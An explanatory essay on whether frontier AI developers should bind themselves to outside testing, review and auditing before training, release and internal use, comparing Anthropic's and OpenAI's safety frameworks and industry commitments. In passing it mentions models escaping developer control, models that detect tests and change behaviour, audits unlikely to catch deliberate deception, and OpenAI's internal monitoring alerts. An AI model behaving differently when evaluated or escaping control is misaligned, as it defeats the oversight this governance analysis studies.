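# Whether frontier AI developers should commit to outside input on development, release and internal use

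## What it means to commit to outside input

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve frameworks as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

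Outside input is information, testing, advice or judgement from people who do not answer to the developer. A developer writing a policy on development, release or internal use can state that it will consult outsiders before a certain decision, state that it may consult them, or leave the subject out. The section on experts in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* begins "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "will", but only for a narrow class of the risk reports that the company publishes. The dispute over outside input is about whether developers should move from "may" to "will", and how far a company's "will" can be relied on when no law enforces it.

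### Three decisions and who takes them

A developer can commit to outside input on three decisions. The first is whether to continue development, which mostly means whether to keep training a model. The second is whether to release the model to customers or the public. The third is about internal use, which means running the model inside the company, for instance to write code or do research, whether or not it is ever released.

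Release is the most visible of the three decisions, but not obviously the most dangerous. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of practices that companies might adopt, has separate entries for continued training, small-scale deployment such as internal use, and large-scale deployment such as public release. The government reasoned that a high-risk model can do harm even if it is never released, because it may leak, be stolen or cause damage while the company's own staff are using it. So a promise to arrange pre-release testing, in which outsiders test a model before customers or the public get it, does not cover decisions about continued training or internal use.

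Inside the company, the chief executive usually makes the final decision. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes every final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about the risk assessment and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk.

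Boards can check a company's executives. OpenAI's board can reverse the CEO's decisions, and OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair of the board committee that oversees safety. But directors help govern the company, however independent their careers, so their review does not count as outside input in the sense used here. Anthropic's trust is closer to an outside body because its trustees do not manage the company, but its powers over risk reports come from a policy that Anthropic wrote and can rewrite.

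### From notification to approval

"Consulting outsiders" covers very different arrangements. They run roughly as follows, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Notification. The developer tells an outside body that something has happened or is about to. The UK government suggested that developers inform the authorities when a model meets a risk threshold, and again before deployment.
2. Sharing results. The developer hands over its own test results and risk assessment. The recipient can find holes in the reasoning but has to take the data on trust.
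3. Model access for testing. Outsiders run their own tests. How much they find depends on the terms, and the British menu includes sufficient time, permission to fine-tune the model (to train it further on chosen material) and a version without its safety mitigations.
4. Advice. Outsiders tell the developer what they think it should do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, can opt to ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence before it.
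5. Audit of practices. Outsiders check whether the company does what its policy commits it to. Anthropic promises one about once a year, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".
6. Embedded evaluators. An outside assessor works inside the developer for a period, with access to internal systems, records and staff.
7. Approval. The decision cannot go ahead until an outsider agrees to it.

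The order is rough because it combines how much outsiders can find out with how much they can change, and an outsider may have much of one and little of the other. An embedded evaluator may see nearly everything but have no authority, while a government office that receives only a notice may have strong powers to act on it. Similarly, a tester knows more than an adviser with no access to the model, but a tester who has signed away the right to publish may have less effect than an adviser who can speak freely.

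Approval differs from the other six because it gives an outsider the final say. A developer with a duty to consult must ask, and may have to wait for an answer, but can then go ahead over the outsider's objection, whereas a developer that needs approval cannot. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an outsider that power in the policies above. Anthropic does not accept an approval requirement alone, but it in effect recommends one for all the relevant developers. It writes in the same policy that the best arrangement for the industry as a whole would probably be for third parties to govern these developers and judge whether their arguments for safety are adequate.

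A duty to consult can still change what a company does, because consultation takes time and can put a written objection on the record where directors, employees and journalists will read it. Anthropic relies on this when it says it wants its external reviewers' judgements to carry weight with the public and its own staff. How much pressure this creates depends on details such as timing. After the CEO approves the report, Anthropic sends it to the board. It commits to sending the report to its reviewers within a week of that, and then asks for public comments within 30 days. A company can keep that promise and still hear the objection only after it has acted. Anthropic adds that it will try to work towards finishing the external review before the board's own.

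A binding commitment, as the term is used here, is a stated duty to seek outside input when a named condition is met. A discretionary clause uses wording such as "may" or "as appropriate" that leaves the developer free not to. The condition matters at least as much as the verb, because a clause with "will" can still be discretionary in practice if the developer judges whether the condition is met. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI writes that it "will" work with third parties to evaluate a model, but only if it deems that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". OpenAI can therefore always decide that deeper testing is not warranted.

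### What can bind a developer

Commitments to outside input differ in what backs them, as well as in the form the input takes. An invented clause about internal use, written at four levels of strength, can help illustrate this.

| What binds | The clause | What an outsider could do if the developer ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a discretionary clause) | "Before internal use of a model above our cyber threshold, we may ask an independent evaluator to test it, as appropriate." | Ask why the company did not bother. There is no breach to point to. |
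| A public promise | "Before internal use of such a model, we will give an independent evaluator ten working days to test it, and we will read the report before we decide." | Accuse the company in public of breaking its word, and hope that staff, customers or investors care. |
| A contract | "The Company shall give the Evaluator ten working days to test any such model, and shall not begin internal use before it has received the Evaluator's report." | The evaluator could go to court for an order or for damages. Other people, with few exceptions, could not. |
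| A law | "No developer shall begin internal use of such a model until an accredited evaluator has had ten working days to test it and has reported." | Complain to the regulator, which could investigate, fine the company or seek a court order. Whether a private person could sue would depend on the statute. |

In every row, including the last, the developer keeps the final say, because it may go ahead once the evaluator has reported, whatever the report contains. Adding "and has consented" would turn the clause into a duty to obtain approval, and those words could be added to the promise or the contract as easily as to the law. The two scales are separate, so a statute can require only notification, and a company can promise to respect an outsider's veto in a web page that it can later edit.

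These remedies can help only after somebody learns of the breach. If a company breaks a promise about release, outsiders can see that the model is on sale and ask where the report is, but they may never learn of a broken promise about internal use unless an employee speaks up or some other rule forces a disclosure.

The weakness of a public promise is that the developer that made it can revise it. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. OpenAI gives itself up to 30 days after a material update to its governance framework to publish the change and the reasons for it. Revisions can also strengthen a promise. According to Anthropic's change log, the April version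 of its policy gave the trust the power to call for an external review.

A more awkward case came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its *Preparedness Framework*. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the higher of its two thresholds. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the announcement came only after OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might already be at that level in cyber capability. The new rules may well be stricter, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes pauses in training that OpenAI made in the same period. Still, OpenAI was choosing its own rules when it already had the model they would govern.

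A contract is harder to change, because the other side has to agree. But the other side may be an evaluator who hopes for access to the next model and so has strong reason not to sue. Contracts also bind the evaluator. Anthropic's reviewers will owe it confidentiality, though the company commits not to restrict what they publish beyond that.

Law is usually the strongest backing for a commitment, but it can enforce only what the commitment says. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, so they have a legal duty to follow their own policies. OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that meets this requirement, but the framework's section on outside experts uses "may", and a company can't violate a statement that it "may" do something. Anthropic's "will" is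 firmer but has weaker backing, because it appears in a policy that Anthropic calls voluntary. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond that policy.

### The texts of 2023 and 2024

The practice began with two sets of promises that governments arranged and companies accepted. The first came in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced that seven US companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had agreed to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. They were to draw on independent experts and test for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias.

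On the scales above, this is access for testing, backed by a public promise. The promise was limited to "all major public releases" of models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies did not commit to outside testing before further training or internal use. They also promised to engage with governments, civil society and academics "as appropriate". *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that the commitments called for some third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The administration described the promises as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

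The second text is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to it, this time including firms from outside the United States such as Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu. More companies had signed by February 2025. The UK government presented the new commitments as building on the American ones. The main commitment was for each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, which some signatories failed to do.

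The Seoul text covers earlier stages of a model's development than the White House one. Companies committed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The commitments on outside input are much weaker. Companies would consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". They should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and should share details too sensitive for the public with such actors "as appropriate". They reaffirmed external red-teaming and dropped the earlier restriction to public releases, but did not specify when it should happen.

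The eighth and last paragraph of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) deals with outsiders. In the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, it begins "Explain how, if at all, external actors" and names governments, civil society, academics and the public. Companies are to explain what part these outsiders play in assessing the risks of the models, judging whether the company's framework is adequate, and checking that the company follows it. At least one press account, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, omits "if at all", which makes the paragraph sound as though it assumed outsiders would be involved.

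Others also read paragraph VIII generously. Britain's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests frontier models (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI), listed it under "third-party scrutiny" in the call for papers for its *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024). The institute asked what access outsiders were getting to frontier models and what chance they had to influence the frameworks. The companies had not agreed to give any particular answer, so a signatory could have kept the commitment in full by publishing a framework that said no outsiders were involved.

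## What developers' safety frameworks promise

The Seoul commitments let each company decide what part, if any, outsiders would play, so promises about outside input are in the frameworks that the companies later wrote. According to METR's index of these frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one as of December 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices.

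Anthropic and OpenAI both attach conditions to their clauses on outside input. The Anthropic row below describes version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026. The OpenAI row combines the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 with the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

| Company | Outsiders named | Decision covered | Trigger | Verb | Government told or consulted | Final say |
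|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expert reviewers with no financial interest in the company | None directly. Reviewers assess a risk report on released models and the riskiest internal ones | The report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | "will" | No duty to tell or consult a government about a model | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on the risk from other developers |
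| OpenAI | Third parties that test models, and "external experts" | Release, in the case of testing | OpenAI deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing | "will" for testing, but "when available and feasible"; "may" for expert input | The governance framework covers model reporting and incident response, in line with Californian and EU rules | The CEO or someone the CEO designates. The board can reverse the decision |

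Anthropic promises that if its models could substitute for the few specialists who can design novel chemical or biological weapons, it will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. This could help governments prepare for the threat, but it doesn't give them a chance to comment on a particular model before Anthropic trains, releases or uses it.

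### What Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 changed

In its change log for 2024, Anthropic described a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment applied regardless of what other developers were doing. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of its safety framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot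 commit to following alone.

Part of the old pledge remains in an appendix, where it depends on what Anthropic's competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions and will delay until it has done so. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

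These promises do not cover a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when the old pledge would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but any company can do that without a policy.

Nathan Calvin described version 3 as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, a criticism to which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. The blogger thezvi describes the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin is right about the general rule. The promise to delay while in the lead is still unilateral in one sense, because no other company has to promise the same, but it lapses when Anthropic decides that it no longer leads.

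Version 3.0 replaced the rule with risk reports, which Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. Each report must describe the models' capabilities, the evidence for them, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk. It covers every publicly available model, and any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research.

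Outsiders who rely on Anthropic's reports mostly learn about a model's internal use after the company has decided on it. Once Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of this kind, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In its next full report, it then reviews how it made the decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable. The policy also provides for earlier outside input, while staff are drafting a report and before the CEO approves it, but Anthropic writes only that it "will usually" seek feedback from trusted external parties.

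### When Anthropic must seek an external review

The duty to obtain an external review is firmer, but it applies only when two conditions are both met. One is that the report is significantly redacted, meaning that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the CEO, the board or the trust can make that finding. This condition makes sense because a company that publishes everything important has less need of a reviewer to read the rest for the public.

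The other condition is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, and this is much narrower than it sounds. It refers only to the automation of AI research. A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it crosses a threshold that can be met in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
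- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, it is plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be about 81-fold (nine times nine). A model could be dangerous in other ways without requiring an outside review. If it could help a well-resourced team develop a novel biological weapon but did not speed up AI research, Anthropic would have to discuss the danger in its risk report. It would have to get an outside review of that report only if the trust requested one.

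Anthropic also revised the threshold in July 2026. Under the revision, AI tools could make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might simply continue in that case. This may be a reasonable way to define runaway acceleration, which Anthropic says has proven difficult to pin down. But the definition also determines when external review is compulsory, so in revising it Anthropic also decided how far its duty to outsiders extends.

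The definition mattered within months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended share prospectus of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document on the model's capabilities and safety), the company had written that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But the duty to obtain a review applies when a report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could conclude that its research as a whole has crossed the threshold and still not have to obtain a review until it concludes that a particular model has done so.

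An outsider had already questioned Anthropic's judgement on this point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. To its credit, Anthropic seems to have arranged this review without being obliged to, unless the trust had asked for one. But because this was more than Anthropic had promised, it could stop arranging such reviews at any time without breaking its word.

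When a review is compulsory, the trust must approve the reviewers, who need experience of testing for dangerous capabilities. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Between them, they see the whole report, except for material that Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to state publicly where they disagree and whether the redactions were justified.

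### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it "will evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. It wanted to build on the existing framework and extend beyond it. The Next Web described the August announcement more strongly, as a rewrite of OpenAI's safety rules.

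OpenAI has specific rules for how its own staff respond to security alerts. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company said monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do. It also wrote that it intends "to involve external organizations" as the approach develops, but it did not name the organisations or the decisions they would be involved in.

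OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for its Preparedness Framework by mid-November. In *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, the company still used the framework to rate its Astra model Critical for cyber capability, and linked to the April 2025 update. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, the company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. It also now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal deployment, and another before it can move from internal to external deployment. These stages correspond closely to the decisions on development, internal use and release, so OpenAI has natural points at which it could promise to consult an outsider.

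OpenAI describes only its own oversight there. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. "May" could simply mean that minor decisions don't need the group's attention. Still, OpenAI appears to have tightened its internal practice considerably after the summer's incidents while leaving its written promise about outside testing as it was in April 2025.

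Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that outside assessors arrived at Anthropic in the autumn, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that they also arrived at OpenAI. The companies had pledged this access separately from the framework texts compared here.

The documents OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for regulators are narrower than their main policies. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond current legal requirements. In the exchange thezvi covers, Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the document most exposed to legal enforcement does not bind the company on the decision outsiders find hardest to observe.

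### How twelve frameworks scored

In a wider study from SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The researchers scored each company on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and supported each score with quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

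The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
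| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet. A company can commit to outside input without a scientific breakthrough, by writing down whom it will consult and who decides afterwards. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, though Microsoft, G42 and Cohere mentioned a similar role.

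The study found that most of the companies leave themselves discretion over important steps, including pausing development, by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". It also found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Several companies measure their risk against that of competitors, which the researchers warned could lower standards across the industry. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, published two months later, goes further by making its promises to delay depend on what competitors do. Anthropic earned its 34% with the previous version, so the score can't be assumed to apply to the current one.

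The low percentages partly reflect Stelling and colleagues' own idea of a good framework, because they took their benchmark from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. They also say low scores may be natural in such a young field. The finding on discretion depends less on the scoring because it concerns phrases that anyone can look up.

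### Who promises to stop, and who judges

METR's comparison of the same twelve companies describes their frameworks without grading them. It finds some form of accountability in all twelve, which METR defines as an intention to set up internal and external oversight. That definition is too broad to distinguish companies that will consult outsiders from those that only say they may. METR's tables are more informative about decisions on development and deployment, because they show which companies set conditions for halting either one if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready.

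| Company | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Covers automated AI research or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes in version 2.2; since February 2026 dependent on competitors | Yes in version 2.2; since February 2026 dependent on competitors | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "AI Self-improvement" |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes, as machine learning research and misalignment |
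| Meta | Yes | Yes | No; cyber, chemical and biological risks only |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes, as loss of control |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes, as advanced autonomy |

Apart from the updates to Anthropic's entries, the table describes the frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Of the other six companies, G42 set conditions for halting both deployment and development, Amazon and Naver set them only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere for neither. Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, also made one of the firmer promises about advice. It committed to develop its tests for dangerous capabilities with "input from relevant experts" before deploying frontier coding models, but did not say that the experts must come from outside the company.

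Most of the six large developers had promised to stop under some condition, but some of these promises are less firm than they sound. METR quotes Meta as writing that "we will stop development" if a model "is assessed" to have reached its critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, but the sentence does not specify who makes that assessment. Meta's framework also does not cover the risk that a model used inside the company might speed up AI research or escape control. Microsoft describes its thresholds as qualitative and values the "important flexibility" this gives it. xAI sets out quantitative thresholds and procedures, but says it "may utilize" them.

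Of the companies compared here, Anthropic most clearly commits to hearing from an outside reviewer without committing to act on the review. When the conditions for a review hold, it must find a qualified reviewer, hand over the report and let the reviewer criticise it in public. Even if the reviewer disagrees with every important claim in the report, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can still go ahead, and the policy doesn't require them to change their plans or respond. Anthropic also doesn't quite promise outside testing, since it includes evaluations by external parties in its reports only "as appropriate".

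OpenAI states in its framework that it does not deploy a model at its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. At the Critical threshold, it also requires such safeguards during development. Astra has now reached the Critical threshold, so this requirement applies to it. Under the framework, OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether an outsider should test the model first.

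## The case for binding developers to consult outsiders

Supporters of binding commitments mainly object to letting developers decide whether outsiders test their models. A duty to consult would remove that choice but still leave developers the final say. Supporters have four reasons for wanting this, which rest on different premises and don't all support the same kind of commitment.

### Promising before the pressure arrives

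A company is most tempted to skip outside advice just before a valuable release, which is also when the advice could matter most, because danger and commercial value tend to rise together. A model that can work unattended for days is worth more to customers and more useful to an attacker. Under a discretionary clause, an executive decides whether to call in outside testers when customers are waiting and a rival may be about to launch. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how safety teams can also be pushed to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. A company can commit to a delay more easily before it knows how much the delay will cost.

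Other industries mostly made such promises too late. The United States began requiring approval before drugs could be sold only after a preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was a partial exception. Industry leaders campaigned for the federal law of 1926 because they believed aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without enforced safety standards. But even there, as Brundage and colleagues note, commercial pressure later overrode safety concerns at Boeing, where regulators had relied too much on the company's own certification of the 737 MAX.

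A developer under pressure can still rewrite the promise or decide that its condition isn't met, which weakens the argument. This is a reason to prefer conditions that outsiders can observe, such as a public release, but a promise about internal use would have to take effect well before release.

### Companies that grade themselves

At an October 2024 workshop co-organised by Humane Intelligence, its chief executive, Rumman Chowdhury, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She thought this could bias the results and make them hard to apply beyond specific settings, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

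Self-grading would be a problem even if every developer were honest, because an honest developer has no good way to prove its honesty. A less careful rival can publish similar claims for less money, and customers can't tell the two apart. Publishing more would help only up to a point, because some details could help an attacker and others mean little to non-specialists. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that although his company's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

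Outsiders can also find problems the developer missed. They bring specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that UK AISI and CAISI found before release and developers then fixed. This is good evidence for outside testing, but weaker evidence for making it compulsory, since the developers gave the institutes access voluntarily.

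Whether a review reassures anyone also depends on who pays for it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed two new state laws on AI auditors, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. Financial auditors have the same problem, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. On this argument, a promise to consult "independent experts" is worth little unless it also specifies who chooses them.

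### A say for the people at risk

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). His complaint was partly about recklessness, but it also raises a question of consent. If a model helps someone make a weapon, or escapes its developer's control, many of the victims will be people who never bought it and had no say in whether to build it.

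Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses political theory to set out what such people are owed. He compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and rates each on six requirements. Three of them bear directly on consultation:

- Non-domination means that nobody holds an uncontrolled power to interfere in other people's lives. Those affected must be able in practice to challenge, review and override decisions.
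- Accountability means that an independent body can see what the decision-maker does, demand a justification and impose consequences.
- Corrigibility, as he applies it to institutions, means that someone outside has enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the system.

A duty to consult meets only part of this standard. It gives outsiders information and may force the developer to justify itself, but it does not let them impose consequences or make the developer delay or withdraw a model. By contrast, Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI as strong on accountability, partly because the agency can issue recalls and withdraw authorisation. He calls the voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design in his sample.

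Rost's ratings are one person's judgement, made with a framework he developed himself, and he offers the patterns he finds as hypotheses. He also acknowledges that six cases aren't enough to determine whether oversight of frontier AI is weak because companies designed it that way or because the models are hard to oversee. Better promises could fix a weak design, but they would do much less if the reviewers can't judge the model either. Rost notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, a problem that access to their weights and training logs doesn't solve.

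Consulting experts also differs from giving the public a say. Roughly three in four Californians said in a Carnegie Endowment survey that the government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They were endorsing a government requirement rather than a company's choice of evaluator, and the public does not elect evaluators such as METR. The argument from consent therefore supports a public body with real authority better than it supports a company's promise to seek advice, although the promise would at least give the public a better-informed account of the risk.

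### Making caution cheaper

The remaining argument is that a developer loses less by waiting for outside review if its rivals wait too. Suppose two developers are ready to release a model and a review takes three weeks. If only one waits, it launches three weeks after its rival, whereas if both wait, each loses three weeks of sales but neither falls behind. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause because it feared being the only company to keep one, and a shared promise would remove much of that fear.

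Rivals have another reason to cooperate, because one company's disaster can hurt them all. After China's 2008 milk scandal, distrust spread to other producers and lasted for years. Brundage and colleagues expect a major AI failure to do similar damage.

Each developer would still gain by quietly skipping the review while the other waited. OpenAI's early post *Improving verifiability in AI development* asks, among other questions, how a developer can check that its competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners". An outsider with access to both companies could confirm that each was keeping its word without revealing either company's secrets to the other.

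Many people who build frontier models also see the pace of development as a collective problem. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter on the subject, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni*, the signatories argued that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

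The strength of this argument depends on which companies commit to consulting outsiders. If only the careful ones do, they take on the burden while the public remains exposed to risks from the others. The argument therefore gives a company good reason to support a rule that binds all developers, but much less reason to bind itself first.

Amodei (2026) thinks a company can gain by being first to adopt a responsible practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this mechanism but doubts the strategy behind it. He thinks Anthropic draws its rivals towards its safety standards, which he considers far too low, while also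 drawing them into a faster race to build superintelligence.

### The auditing proposal

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues turned several of these arguments into a detailed proposal. Some of the many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their employers could gain if developers had to commission more reviews, which is a reason to read the proposal with some care, but these co-authors also have experience of the work.

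An auditor would use secure access to confidential information to verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

The proposal requires auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. A public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has much broader permissions. The company may loosen a safety filter the week after the audit. Or it may protect its product well but secure its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) badly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Auditors would therefore also look at how the company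 makes decisions and how it uses its computing hardware, which could reveal a large unannounced training run.

How much an audit can establish depends on time and access, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Time | Main access | What it can establish | Feasibility as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Some errors; unlikely to detect deliberate deception | Possible now |
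| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, staff interviews | More errors, including in the company's own tests, some of which auditors rerun | Expected by mid-2026 |
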